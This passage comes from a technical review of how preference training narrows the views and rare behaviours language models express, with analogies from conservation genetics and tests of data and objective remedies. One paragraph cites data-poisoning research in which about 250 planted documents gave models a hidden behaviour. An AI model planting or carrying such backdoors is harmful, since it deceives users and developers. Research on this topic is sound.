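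At each checkpoint, the researchers measured three things:

1. The default: which of the two options the model picked when the prompt gave no instructions about values.
2. Steerability: the share of questions on which the model picked the matching option when told to favour one side, and again when told to favour the other.
3. Recognition: the share of questions on which the model could identify which option expressed each side.

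Before training, Llama-3.1 was steerable on 88% of questions and recognised both sides on 76%. After three passes of SFT, it picked the trained side by default on practically every question, steerability fell to 0.9%, and recognition fell to 11%. The results were almost the same for work and family, topics the training had not covered, so the model had learned a general preference and not just a set of answers.

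The loss was much milder when the model wrote its own answers. A judge model rated these from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral and 7 as full agreement with the requested side. When told to argue against its training, Llama-3.1 scored 6.28 before SFT and 5.12 afterwards, so on average it still argued for the opposing view, even though it almost never picked that view from a list. By the definition used here, the opposing view was close to absent on request in multiple-choice tests but only weakened in ordinary writing.

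With DPO, the model's default answers collapsed at every setting, but steerability stayed above 80% with a KL weight of 2 and fell below 25% with a weight of 0.05. A stronger KL penalty can therefore keep other views available through steering even when it does not keep them in the default answers.

The reinforcement learning results are less consistent. The share of default answers on the trained side rose from 52% with a KL weight of 0.2 to 92% with a weight of 0.001. But steerability in free writing fell at every weight, and fell furthest at some of the higher ones. Dierking and colleagues ran each configuration only once, and many of these models put less than 40% of their probability on the two answer letters, which makes their multiple-choice scores less reliable.

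The researchers also tested conflicting preferences by reversing the preferred answer on a random 25% of the training questions. With the weakest penalty, the model still chose the majority's side by default 93% of the time, about the same as with unanimous preferences. With 45% reversed, it did so 70% of the time. Random reversals look more like careless labelling than like a minority with settled views, so it is reasonable for a reward model to smooth them out. Real dissenters would tend to disagree with the majority on the same questions, which might leave a clearer signal.

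When steering failed, the model usually failed at recognition too. This suggested that it could no longer tell which answer the opposing view called for, rather than that it was refusing to give it. Dierking and colleagues tested this by training the collapsed Llama models only to match options with descriptions of each side. Recognition rose to 94% and steerability to 95%, while their default answer stayed on the trained side for 90% of questions. Steerability in free writing also rose above its original level, although 13% of the answers were invalid.

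A small amount of training had made the opposing views available again without changing the model's default answers. Some of the improvement may come from the similar wording of the recognition and steering prompts. The explanation also fits less well in a second test, on US survey questions that divide political groups. There, one-sided training reduced steerability from 46% to 31% even though recognition, the model's ability to tell the two sides apart, rose from 13% to 33%. Recognition training still helped, raising steerability to 66%.

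Both tests started with two known positions and correct examples of each. If nobody had described a view, there would be no examples of it to train on and no way to notice that it had disappeared.

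## Which rare preferences and behaviours should be kept

Dierking and colleagues' recognition training restored opposing views on request but left default answers one-sided. Whether that counts as a success depends on what a model should do when people disagree. Researchers have proposed several targets, which can require different answers to the same question.

### Four targets and one recipe

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define three kinds of pluralism:

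- Overton pluralism: the model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population agree with it.
- Steerable pluralism: the model faithfully reflects a particular view when asked to.
- Distributional pluralism: the model gives each answer as often as a stated population would.

A fourth target is average user welfare, the mean utility that users get from the model's answers.

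Suppose people ask a model for a stew recipe. Recipe A contains pork and recipe B does not. Eighty percent of users slightly prefer A, and the other 20% avoid pork for religious reasons. On a scale from 0 to 1, A is worth 0.6 to the majority and 0 to the minority, while B is worth 0.5 to the majority and 1 to the minority.

| Target | What the model should do | Average utility |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Give both recipes in every reply | Up to 0.68, less if people mind the longer reply |
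| Steerable | Give whichever recipe the user specifies | 0.68 if everyone specifies |
| Distributional | Give A in 80% of replies and B in 20% | 0.50 |
| Average welfare, same answer for everyone | Always give B | 0.60 |

Maximising average welfare favours the minority here only because the minority has a lot at stake. If B were worth 0.3 to the minority instead of 1, always giving A would have the higher average, 0.48 against 0.46. A rule that maximises the utility of the worst-off group would still choose B. Sorensen and colleagues describe a family of welfare functions that ranges from maximising the average to maximising the utility of the worst-off group, so a developer has to decide how much weight to give the worst-off. These calculations also assume that a utility of 0.5 means the same for everyone, which developers can't be sure of from ratings.

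A view held by 1% of people may have too little support to count as reasonable, so a model could meet the Overton target without mentioning it. Under distributional pluralism, the model would express the view in 1% of its answers. Steerability can protect a view however rare, but only if someone has included it among the views the model can be steered towards. Steering by a broad label, such as a nationality, can also produce a stereotype.

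Distributional pluralism also needs a reference population. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives an example with two equally large groups, where 80% of one and 20% of the other choose the same answer. A model that reversed these figures would match the overall 50/50 split but misrepresent both groups.

Current training seems to move models away from this target. Sorensen and colleagues measured the distance between models' survey answers and people's, both before and after the models were aligned, with zero meaning a perfect match. For Gemma-7B and US respondents, the distance rose from 0.36 to 0.52, and it also rose in nearly all their other comparisons.

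### Why votes can miss the stakes

RLHF may not do well even on average welfare, because the comparisons it trains on record which answer someone chose but not how much the choice mattered to them.

Suppose someone who values A more than B by an amount d picks A with probability σ(sd), where s measures how sharply people's choices follow their utilities. If s is 10, members of the majority pick recipe A 73% of the time, and members of the minority pick B almost every time. Recipe A then wins about 58% of the pooled comparisons. With a KL weight β of 0.1 and a reference model that gives both recipes equally often, the trained model would give A about 97% of the time, although B has the higher average utility.

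This happens because σ flattens out as preferences get stronger. The minority's preference is ten times as strong as the majority's, but it moves each person's choices only about twice as far from an even split, by 50 percentage points instead of 23. Since the majority is four times as large, it wins. Less predictable raters would help, because B would win most comparisons if s were below about 5.

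The developer can't correct for this using the votes alone. If everybody preferred A by 0.034, A would also win about 58% of comparisons, and in that case it would be the better answer. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this ambiguity arises even with a single prompt and two answers. They also report that, under some conditions, collecting two comparisons from each person instead of one reveals enough about the different types of rater to resolve the ambiguity.

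### Distortion and the defence of RLHF

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the possible loss of welfare. The distortion of a training method is

$$\max_{\text{populations}} \; \frac{\text{best achievable average utility}}{\text{average utility of the trained model}}$$

A value of 1 means that nothing is lost. In the recipe example, always giving A has a ratio of 0.60/0.48, or 1.25, but distortion refers to the worst possible population. If each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

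$$\frac{s}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-s}}{1-e^{-s}}$$

when there are many possible answers. This is about 1.08 for s = 1 and 5 for s = 10.

The proof uses a small minority with a lot at stake. Suppose s is 10 and 4.8% of people get a utility of 1 from one particular answer and nothing from any other. Everyone else gets nothing from that answer and 0.01 from each of the others. Votes then split evenly between every pair of answers, so the data can't be used to identify the minority's answer, even though its average utility is five times that of any other.

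Nash learning from human feedback achieves this minimum distortion. It searches for a model that no permitted alternative beats on average in pairwise comparisons. RLHF and DPO do worse, and with a limit on KL divergence their distortion can grow exponentially with s. Gölz and colleagues show this with an example that has three possible answers. Most people love answer c and slightly like a, while a tiny minority loves b. Nearly all the comparisons involve c, which usually wins, but the minority's strong preference gives b slightly more wins than a. The reference model almost never produces c, and the KL limit prevents training from changing that. RLHF therefore leads the model to produce b rather than a, because b won more often.

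In this case, RLHF fails by serving a tiny minority to the detriment of almost everyone else. Low average welfare and neglect of minorities are therefore separate problems, and solving one may not solve the other. Nash learning would still give recipe A whenever the KL limit allowed it, because A wins most comparisons.

In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues defend RLHF. They analyse a version that caps extreme rewards (reward clipping) and find that the exponential loss comes from a mismatch between the answers people compared and the answers the reference model produces. In a representative case, distortion grows roughly in proportion to s times the logarithm of the mismatch. Without a mismatch, RLHF's distortion is within a constant factor of the best possible.

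This answers the most alarming result, but every method still has some minimum distortion. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, measured distortion using comparisons simulated from people's ratings of four coffees. Nash learning had an average distortion of 1.28 for the worst-served group, and a method that could give different groups different answers reduced this to 1.08. These figures may be unusually low, because people probably have less at stake in coffee than in religion.

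Brodkey and colleagues also point out that a guarantee for the whole population does not cover each group within it. Always giving recipe A provides the population with four-fifths of its achievable welfare but leaves the minority with nothing. With information about each user's group, the model could serve both groups and reach an average of 0.68, higher than any single answer achieves.

The defence of RLHF is less reassuring when training is repeated. Collecting new comparisons from the latest model and resetting the reference to that model keeps the two distributions close, but resetting the reference also drives the probability of a minority's answer towards zero. Gölz and colleagues compare the trained model only with models within a set KL divergence of the reference. Once earlier rounds have almost removed an answer, no model within that limit can give it often, so every round can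 have low distortion even though the answer is lost over the whole series.

### Rare behaviours that ought to go

Some rare behaviours are abusive, mistaken or deceptive, and a developer who preserved all variety would preserve these too. If 5% of a population believed a false claim about vaccines, a model that matched the population exactly would repeat it in 5% of its answers on the subject. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest matching the population only within a range of reasonable answers. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) similarly argues for adapting models to individuals within safety limits that apply to everyone.

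A rare behaviour does not always reflect a minority preference. Few users want a model to make mistakes or deceive them, so removing these behaviours rarely conflicts with anyone's considered preferences. Removing abuse is harder to justify this way because some people do want it. The case for removing it is that it harms others, and the number of people who hold a preference does not show whether it is harmful.

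Rarity is no reason to tolerate a harmful behaviour either. In a service that gives 100 million answers a day, a behaviour that appears in one answer in a million would appear about 100 times a day. It may also be hard to remove, because reward updates have little effect on behaviours that the model seldom shows. And since reward can reinforce harmless traits that happen to accompany rewarded behaviour, stronger pressure against a harmful behaviour may also remove harmless traits that tend to appear with it.

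### Protecting variation of unknown value

In a similar dispute, some conservation geneticists argued that variation with no known effect has no simple relationship to extinction risk, and that conservation should focus on variants known to affect survival or reproduction. Kardos, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *The Crucial Role of Genome-Wide Genetic Variation in Conservation*, replied that protecting variation across the whole genome is usually safer.

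They argue in part that nobody knows enough to choose which genes to protect. Most traits depend on many genes with small effects. Even the well-studied immune genes of the major histocompatibility complex, a common candidate for protection, include harmful variants and others that help only in certain environments. Managing a population to preserve a few chosen genes can also speed up the loss of variation elsewhere in the genome. Researchers who have questioned the emphasis on genome-wide variation accept some of these limits. Kyriazis, Robinson and Lohmueller (2023), in *Using Computational Simulations to Model Deleterious Variation and Genetic Load*, say that genomic methods cannot accurately predict how mutations affect fitness.

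The other side pointed to small populations that have survived for a long time with little variation. Kardos and colleagues respond that this evidence leaves out populations that died out under similar conditions. A list of views compiled from current models' answers would have the same flaw, since it would include only the views that survived training.

The geneticists also disagree about purging, in which inbreeding exposes harmful recessive alleles and selection then removes them. In a doctoral dissertation, Kyriazis calls purging a key factor in the continued health of a population on Isle Royale. Kardos and colleagues accept that purging happens but doubt that it does enough. Alpine ibex, which once fell to about 100 animals, have fewer severely harmful alleles than Iberian ibex, which fell only to about 1,000, but they have more mildly harmful ones. In small populations, chance can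 spread mildly harmful alleles to every animal.

Preference training may have a similar weakness. Raters can reject a glaring fault, while a mildly annoying habit they barely notice becomes universal. But purging itself has no close counterpart in language models, because they do not carry a second copy of each behaviour that hides the first. Developers can look for a harmful behaviour and train against it directly, so they do not need to narrow the model's other answers to expose it.

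The best reason to keep variety whose value is unknown is that conditions change. *Population Size in Evolutionary Biology Is More Than the Effective Size* notes that an allele that is neutral or mildly harmful in one environment can quickly become beneficial in another. Raters' standards can change too, as Beam's did, and reinforcement learning can strengthen a newly valued answer only if the model still produces it.

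The argument for keeping variety in case it is needed later is weaker for models than for animals. Inbreeding can reduce animals' survival and fertility, but a model with a narrow range of behaviours doesn't die out. Developers can also store old checkpoints and text at little cost, so a variant can disappear from the current model and still be recoverable. A good archive may therefore be enough to meet future needs.

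Keeping rare preferences because they may become useful later is not enough for the people who hold them now. People, unlike alleles, may have a claim to a service that works for them, whether or not their preference ever becomes useful to anyone else. Keeping the preference in the model may not satisfy that claim. If a fifth of users avoid pork and prefer recipe B, and the model gives B in a random 20% of its replies, B would count as preserved by every measure of variety. But four fifths of the B replies would go to people who prefer A, and people who avoid pork would still get a recipe they can't use 80% of the time.

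### Deliberate removal and unnoticed loss

Developers will remove some behaviours whichever target they choose, and the impossibility theorem for repeated curation suggests that they can't avoid trade-offs between groups. But they can state which behaviours they intend to remove and why. Although this doesn't make their decision right, it lets users object and lets outsiders test whether training removed only those behaviours.

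When a preference or behaviour is lost without anyone noticing, there is no decision to challenge. Halpern and colleagues observe that combining conflicting judgments into one reward makes trade-offs between values but hides how they were made. Users may never learn that a view has gone or why, and the developer might not know either.

Before each round, a developer could list the behaviours it wants to remove, then check afterwards for other losses. It would treat any unlisted loss as a fault until someone had examined it and decided whether to accept it. The check would cover only behaviours that someone had already described, so the developer would also need to keep the earlier model in case a user later reported that something was missing.

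## Tests of remedies that change the data

The simplest remedies keep the training method the same and change the text used in each round, the people who rate it, or the answers they choose between. Conservation geneticists have managed small populations for decades, and each of their main methods has a rough counterpart in training.

| Conservation method | Counterpart in training | How close the match is |
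|---|---|---|
| A few migrants in every generation | Fresh human text in every round | Close for drift, poor under selection |
| Genetic rescue by one large introduction | One large addition of outside text | Restores variety, but not by the route that made the animals healthier |
| Equal founder contributions and mean kinship | Equal or adjusted weights for raters | Close for uneven contributions, loose for opinions |
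| Stored seed and tissue | Saved text, ratings and model weights | Very close, and much cheaper |
| Avoiding outbreeding depression | Checking whether data sources conflict | Loose |

### A few migrants in every generation

Geneticists often recommend that an isolated population receive at least one migrant per generation. This number doesn't depend on the population's size, so a population of 5,000 needs no more migrants than a population of 50.

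Gilestro derived the equivalent for a chain of models. In each round, a model learns from n samples of the previous model's output and m real samples from a source that never changes. If the source has heterozygosity H*, the chain settles at

$$H_{eq} = H^*\,\frac{m(2n+m-1)}{n+2nm+m^2} \;\approx\; H^*\,\frac{2m}{2m+1}$$

where the approximation holds if real samples are a small minority. One real sample per round keeps two thirds of the source's heterozygosity and ten keep 95%, whether the training set holds 200 samples or two million. An animal carries two copies of each gene, so one migrant counts as two samples and keeps 80%.

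We can see why n drops out by tracing two answers back through the rounds. In any one round, the chance that both are copies of the same earlier answer is about 1/n, and the chance that one of them came from the real source is about 2m/n. If we reach a shared earlier answer first, the two answers are identical. If we reach a real sample first, they differ as often as two draws from the source do. A larger training set makes both events rarer by the same factor, so the chance of reaching a real sample first stays at 2m/(2m + 1).

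This result applies to the long run, but language models have been through few rounds. With 300 samples on a topic and one real sample per round, the chain would cover only about a tenth of the distance to its final level in ten rounds. With no real data, it would lose only 3% of its heterozygosity over the same period. For developers concerned about drift, the loss of particular variants is therefore a bigger worry than the loss of heterozygosity, and preventing it takes far more fresh data.

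A batch of 1/p real samples has a 63% chance of containing a variant with share p in the source, by the earlier formula for missed variants. A 95% chance takes about 3/p samples. A behaviour found in one real example in 10,000 needs at least 10,000 real examples in every round. Gilestro describes this as a lower bound, because a single copy that enters the pool can still be lost when the next model samples from it.

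The same chain can satisfy one rule and fail the other. Suppose each round adds ten real samples to 200 inherited ones, which keeps 95% of heterozygosity. But a variant with a 1% share in the source would receive a new copy only about once in ten rounds. By the standard theory of drift with migration, it would be missing from roughly 60% of the training sets.

Real text preserves rare items better when developers target it at particular topics. In a simulation, Gilestro divided 1,000 items into ten topics and allocated the same number of real samples in two ways. About half of a topic's rare items survived when it received all the samples, compared with 7% when the samples were spread over all ten topics. The comparison leaves out the effect on the other nine topics, which got no real data under the first plan, so developers still have to decide which topics matter. Untargeted text can also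 help a lot, as Le showed with chains in which a tenth of the text was fresh.

There is also some evidence from large language models that the number of examples matters, rather than their share of the data. Gilestro cites research on data poisoning, in which someone plants text to give a model a hidden behaviour. About 250 documents were enough for models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest trained on more than twenty times as much data as the smallest. But the rest of the data usually contains little that conflicts with a planted behaviour, whereas a minority's answer competes with the majority's answer to the same question.

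### When the reward disfavours the variant

The count rule fails once the reward works against a variant. Let m now stand for the fresh share of the training set, s for the fraction of its share that the variant loses to selection in each round, and q* for its share in the fresh source. While its share q of the model's output is small, the next round starts from

$$q' = (1-m)(1-s)\,q + m\,q^*$$

The first term is the model's own output after selection and the second is the fresh text. This is the earlier equation for a chain with reference data, with a fixed penalty in place of the curation factor. The share stops changing when q′ equals q, which gives

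$$q = \frac{m\,q^*}{m+s-ms}$$

With 5% fresh data, a disadvantage of 50% per round and a source share of 10%, the variant settles at 0.005/0.525, or slightly under 1%. The formula depends on the fresh data's share of the training set, not on the set's size. Ten fresh examples among 200 are nearly 5% of the data, but ten among two million are 0.0005%, and the variant would then settle at about one in a million. Those ten examples would still have kept 95% of heterozygosity against drift.

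The table shows where a variant with a 10% share in the source would settle:

| Fresh share of the data | 1% disadvantage per round | 10% disadvantage | 50% disadvantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.0% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 8.4% | 3.4% | 1.0% |
| 30% | 9.8% | 8.1% | 4.6% |

To keep a variant at half its source share, fresh text has to make up s/(1 + s) of the training data, where s is the variant's disadvantage. That is about 1% when s is 1%, which any developer could supply, but a third when s is 50%. In the earlier example with a 60/40 vote and β at 0.1, a rare answer would lose about 98% of its share in each round with a reset reference, so fresh text would have to make up almost half of the data.

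A developer can also raise the balance without using more fresh data, by choosing a source in which the variant is common. If half of the fresh examples express the variant instead of a tenth, it settles at 4.8% instead of 1%. Targeted data works this way, but the variant's final share then depends on how many examples the developer chose to include rather than on how many people hold the view.

The balance also depends on where the fresh text enters the pipeline. The formula assumes that fresh text is not filtered. If a developer adds it during supervised fine-tuning and then runs preference training, selection also acts on the fresh examples, and the balance in the first example falls from about 1% to about 0.5%.

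Unlike fresh text, a new batch of ratings from the same public contains no examples of the variant. It only measures the majority's preference again, and training on it repeats the selection that the fresh text is supposed to offset. If a developer reports that a tenth of each round's data is "fresh human data", the effect depends on whether that data is text or ratings.

### One large introduction: the Florida panther

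Small, regular additions prevent loss of genetic diversity, but some populations have already lost too much, and new mutations would restore it too slowly to help. Kovacs, Ho and colleagues, in *Genomic data confirms that mutation cannot restore genetic diversity*, calculate that a population with an effective size of 20 loses half of its heterozygosity in about 30 generations. If its effective size then rose to 500, it would need about 2,300 generations to recover 95% of the original level. Losses can also continue after numbers recover. Van Oosterhout, Speak and colleagues (2026), in *Genomic erosion in the assessment of species' extinction risk and recovery potential*, call this delay drift debt and warn that a population may look genetically healthy just after a decline.

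Genetic rescue brings in animals from another population to reverse the damage. The best-documented case is the Florida panther. By the mid-1990s, only 20 to 30 were left, and many had heart defects, undescended testicles or kinked tails. In 1995, wildlife managers released eight female pumas from Texas, five of which are known to have bred.

Onorato, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-generational benefits of genetic rescue*, used 40 years of records on 1,192 panthers to track the effects of releasing Texas pumas in Florida. The effective population size rose from 2.7 to 62.1, and the number of animals grew more than fivefold. The share of panthers with kinked tails fell from 85% to 22%, and the share of males with undescended testicles fell from 55% to 7%. The improvement was still visible five generations after the release. The study had no second Florida population without Texas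 pumas for comparison, but panthers of mixed ancestry had these defects less often than panthers of mainly Florida ancestry, so better habitat or protection is unlikely to explain the whole change.

*Genetic rescue of Florida panthers reduced homozygosity but did not swamp ancestral genotypes* (Aguilar-Gómez, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports, from genome sequences, that heterozygosity more than doubled after the rescue. The panthers carried no fewer harmful variants, but the variants did less harm because more panthers also had a working copy of the gene. In the paper's simulations, the gain in fitness faded within about 20 generations if the effective population size stayed at 50, because relatives began to breed with each other again. *Monitoring genetic mutations will be important for Florida panther management*, a University of Central Florida article, reports that 33% of the harmful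 mutations in today's panthers came only from the Texas newcomers.

The training counterpart is a single large addition of human text, or of output from an unrelated model, to a chain that has become narrow. It could restore lost variants, as the Texas pumas restored alleles. But models lack second copies that could hide faults, so the figures for tails and testicles are not evidence about models.

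The fading of the benefit does carry over, and selection would make it much faster. Suppose one large addition raises a variant to 10% of a model's answers, and the reward then halves its odds in every round. After five rounds, the variant would be down to about 0.35%. A single addition helps against drift, or after a developer has fixed the reward that caused the decline. Otherwise, the developer has to keep adding examples of the variant regularly.

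### Too much of the wrong source

Introductions can also do harm through outbreeding depression, a fall in fitness when distant populations interbreed. This happens when the newcomers' genes replace variants suited to local conditions or work badly with the local genes. The managers in Florida had aimed for about 20% Texas ancestry in the panthers and got 44% to 52%, but Onorato and colleagues still found no sign of outbreeding depression. In the panthers they sequenced, Aguilar-Gómez and colleagues found no part of the genome where Texas ancestry had completely replaced Florida ancestry. Kovacs and colleagues consider such worries "often overstressed".

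Replacement may be a more serious risk for models, because fresh data lowers the share of everything it does not contain. If the fresh source lacks a variant, q* is zero, and a fresh share of 30% removes 30% of the variant's remaining share in each round, even when the reward is neutral. After five rounds, 17% of its original share would be left. Habits that developers add after pretraining are most at risk. Ordinary web text contains few examples of a chatbot admitting that it can't answer, so adding a lot of it would gradually reduce the abstention that Beam's developers had trained into it.

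The other kind of harm, in which two sets of genes clash, has a counterpart in merged models. Gilestro trained pairs of language models to sort lists in opposite directions when the request didn't specify one, then averaged their weights. The merged models scored between 0.02 and 0.16 on those requests, while each parent model scored about 0.24. Pairs trained on unrelated skills merged without trouble, even after longer training. Across 39 pairs, the best predictor of damage was how often the two parents disagreed on the same questions, though the correlation was only moderate, at about 0.45.

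Mixing data is less destructive than averaging weights, because a model trained on two conventions can learn to use each of them part of the time or in different contexts. Disagreement between sources is a warning sign when it concerns something like how to format a date, and the developer should settle on one format. But when sources disagree about a contested value, such as how to care for an elderly parent, the new data may have been meant to supply that disagreement.

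### Who is asked

Zoos face a problem that resembles an uneven pool of raters. A captive population descends from a few founders, and if some of them bred much more than others, their genes crowd out the rest. Breeders therefore try to equalise the founders' contributions. They usually do so through mean kinship, an animal's average relatedness to the whole population, itself included:

$$mk_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_{ij}$$

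Here f_ij is the probability that a gene copy drawn from animal i and one drawn from animal j descend from the same founder copy. The average of mk over all animals is the expected share of the founders' heterozygosity that the population has lost. Breeding from animals with low mean kinship slows the loss, because few other animals carry their genes.

The first half of this method transfers directly. In the earlier example of 40 raters, five of whom supplied half the labels, equal weights would raise the effective number of raters from 17.5 to 40. The second half transfers less well. Breeders can use pedigrees to see who is related, but there is no equivalent record of whose opinions are similar. A developer could give more weight to raters who seldom agree with others, but that would also give more weight to people who click at random. Demographic groups are the usual substitute for pedigrees.

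Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, tested such a substitute with the PRISM dataset. They used sortition, the lottery that selects members of citizens' assemblies. An algorithm draws panels that match the US population on seven attributes, such as age, religion and education, while keeping the lowest chance of selection for any rater as high as possible. "Hard Panel" training used only the ratings of one such panel, made up of 145 of the 1,394 raters. "Soft Panel" training used everyone's ratings, weighted by each person's chance of selection. In both, a rater's total weight did not depend on how many comparisons they had made, which is the closest equivalent in this literature to equal founder contributions.

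The experiments used DPO to train Llama models with up to eight billion parameters, and a model judged the answers against 75 principles that about 1,000 Americans had proposed and voted on. For the largest model, Hard Panel beat training on the unweighted pool in 61.8% of comparisons, while Soft Panel beat it in only 52.0%.

The gap between the two panels is puzzling because Sana and colleagues prove that the Soft Panel objective equals the average Hard Panel objective over all the panels the lottery could draw, so a difference in representativeness can't explain it. They drew only one panel, which may have been lucky. Its dataset was also smaller, so training went through each comparison about 20 times instead of twice. When they shortened the training until the models' weights had changed by similar amounts, the ranking stayed the same, but a test with several panels would have been more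 convincing. Only 56 of the 145 panel members had taken part from the United States. A later version, *Pluralistic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, adds a second dataset and describes the correction as useful but dependent on the dataset, with Soft Panel doing relatively better when the lottery would discard much of the best data.

A small balanced panel can miss rare preferences, and this loss would not appear in the win rates. If 1% of people hold a view unrelated to the seven attributes, a panel of 145 has a 23% chance of including none of them, compared with less than one in a million for the full pool. This is the bottleneck problem again, because the panel improves the balance among common views while losing some rare ones. The principles used for scoring also came from a public vote, so the test measured agreement with widely shared views. Reweighting would not remove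 selection either, because the majority outvotes the minority even on a perfectly representative panel.

*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) used PRISM with simulated raters and found that both a jury's membership and its voting rule could change the outcome substantially, especially when the jurors disagreed.

The largest test with real raters comes from Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*. They collected ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany on answers to questions related to gender. Raters disagreed about 85% of the answers. The researchers then trained seven models on the toxicity ratings, using five ways of handling the disagreement, and had another model score the results:

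| Ratings used for training | Fall in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| All ratings | 0.242 |
| Average rating for each answer | 0.229 |
| Majority vote | 0.158 |
| One rater chosen for each answer | 0.146 |
| Only answers with full agreement | 0.039 |

The amount of data explains part of this pattern. Requiring full agreement left only about 260 of the 1,761 answers, while the first method used all 5,475 ratings. But averaging also reduces each answer to a single rating, and it did much better than majority voting, so the minority's ratings seem to contain useful information. Majority voting was hardly better than asking one person. This result is a bad sign for rules like the one in Beam's training, which kept only the three most similar of five labels.

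Ali and colleagues found that changing the raters had smaller effects than changing the method. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. Replacing a five-point scale with a yes/no question reduced the improvement from 0.242 to 0.198. However, less toxicity is a goal most people share, and the models were trained for only one round. The study found that dissenting ratings help a model learn a common standard, but this does not show that the dissenters' own preferences survive.

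### What raters are shown

No weighting scheme helps raters who never see the answer they want. Zhang and colleagues give the example of somebody who tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some users would prefer a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the model offers four secular replies, the religious users must pick one of them, and the dataset records a preference for it.

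Prompting for diverse values, a technique called negatively correlated sampling, can have a large effect on the data. Only 15% of ordinary sets of four answers contained one with traditional values, so if a fifth of raters prefer such answers, at most 3% of all choices could go to them. The technique raised the share of sets with a traditional answer to 60%, which raises that maximum to 12%.

They then tested whether models could learn from the difference. They built three versions of PRISM with the same prompts. The candidate answers were ordinary samples from a single Llama model in the first version, the original answers from 21 models in the second, and negatively correlated answers from the same Llama model in the third. A judge model chose whichever answer better fitted a given value, such as traditional or secular, and the researchers trained new models on its choices.

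With ordinary candidates, the trained models beat their starting versions on the chosen value only about half the time, whether the candidates came from one model or 21. With negatively correlated candidates, the models whose weights the researchers changed won about 70% to 90% of the time. Even secular values became easier to teach, because the judge has little to choose between when all four answers are secular.

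This experiment is the strongest evidence for any remedy that changes the data, because the prompts and the judge stayed the same and only the candidates differed. But the judge applied one value at a time, as if all raters shared it. The experiment therefore shows that a preference can become learnable, but didn't test what happens to that preference when most raters disagree with it.

An earlier example suggests that this depends on how the model is then trained. In that example, a fifth of raters favoured B over A by nine to one, and the rest favoured A by the same margin. If every rater saw one answer of each kind, B would win 26% of the choices in every round, however rare it had become in the model's ordinary output. A model trained to imitate the chosen answers would keep giving B about 26% of the time, and the minority would no longer need to see many samples to find its answer. But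 if the reference model were reset each round, training on a single reward fitted to all the votes would still make B rarer every time, however good the candidates were.

The method also relies on the model to generate the missing answers. Even with the new prompt, 40% of the sets contained no traditional answers, and a view that the model can no longer express will not appear in any set. So people may have to write some of the candidate answers in later rounds.

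### Archives of data and models

Conservationists can use seed banks and frozen tissue to bring back variants that a living population has lost. Saved copies of earlier models are a very close equivalent, and they are easier to restore. Seeds age and animals need surrogate mothers, but a developer can copy a model file exactly and run a version from five rounds ago the same day.

Gilestro ran the closest thing to a test. Lineages of a small language model learned one new skill per generation for six generations. Lineages that never merged their weights with another model's ended with an average accuracy of 0.80 over the six skills. Merging in every generation with the lineage's own ancestor from three generations earlier lowered this to 0.66, and merging with a current model from another lineage lowered it to 0.27.

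Stored examples look more promising. In the same experiment, each training set combined 300 new examples with 150 from skills the lineage had learned earlier. In lineages that did not have to merge, accuracy on the first skill rose from 0.85 to 0.88 over the generations. Gilestro did not run a version without the old examples, so it is unclear how much of this was due to them. Meta restored rhyming in Llama 2 using samples from earlier versions, which also suggests that stored examples help. Both cases concern abilities that the reward favoured or at least did not penalise. When the reward does penalise a behaviour, archived text is subject to the same balance as any other fresh text, and how much of the behaviour survives depends on that text's share of the data.

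The archive must have been saved before the rare examples were lost. In one of Gilestro's simulations, a chain whose source of "real" data was replaced with its own collapsed output never regained the missing items, however much of that data it received. A developer who keeps only the last two or three rounds of data and draws replacement examples from them could have the same problem.

Saved weights are more useful than saved answers for recovering rare variants. An archive of 1,000 answers to a question has a 37% chance of containing no example of a variant that makes up 0.1% of answers, but a developer who kept the weights can sample another 10,000. Old weights also preserve errors and outdated opinions, so their answers are better used as candidates for people to judge than as training data.

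Individual ratings are easily lost, because many preference datasets store one final label per comparison, with no record of who gave it or who disagreed. Zhang and colleagues released a dataset of 233,319 comparisons in which at least ten people rated each of 2,582 prompts, partly because an older, widely used dataset had only one rater per prompt. Sana and colleagues could test their panels only because PRISM records its raters' age, religion and education, which few public datasets do. Such records raise privacy problems, but if a developer keeps only the majority's choice, no later change of weights or voting rule can recover the votes against it.

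## Tests of remedies that change the objective or keep models separate

Better data cannot protect a minority's answer if training fits one reward to everybody's votes and then pushes the model towards whatever scores highest. Some remedies therefore change what training maximises, and others give different groups their own reward models or language models. Nearly all the published tests stop after one round of training, so we have to rely mostly on the formulas to predict what happens in later rounds.

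### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, start from an impossibility result. They compare a model trained on a single reward with the model that would suit a particular group u best, and measure the gap between the two by that group's own reward, less the KL penalty. When groups disagree, the gap is at least

$$C\,\frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta_u)}{\beta^2}$$

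where η_u is the group's share of the raters, ε measures how distinctive its choices are, and C collects some constants. Smaller and more distinctive groups therefore have a larger guaranteed loss. The effect of size in this bound is modest, though, since shrinking a group from 20% to 1% of raters only raises 1 − η_u from 0.80 to 0.99. The result also reaches beyond single rewards. If two groups want different answers, no single model can be the best one for both, so a developer can only choose how to divide the loss.

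MaxMin-RLHF divides it by maximising the reward of the worst-off group:

$$\max_\pi\; \min_u\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[r_u(y)] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The algorithm has three steps:

1. Start with one reward model per supposed group, and assign each rater to the reward model that best predicts their choices.
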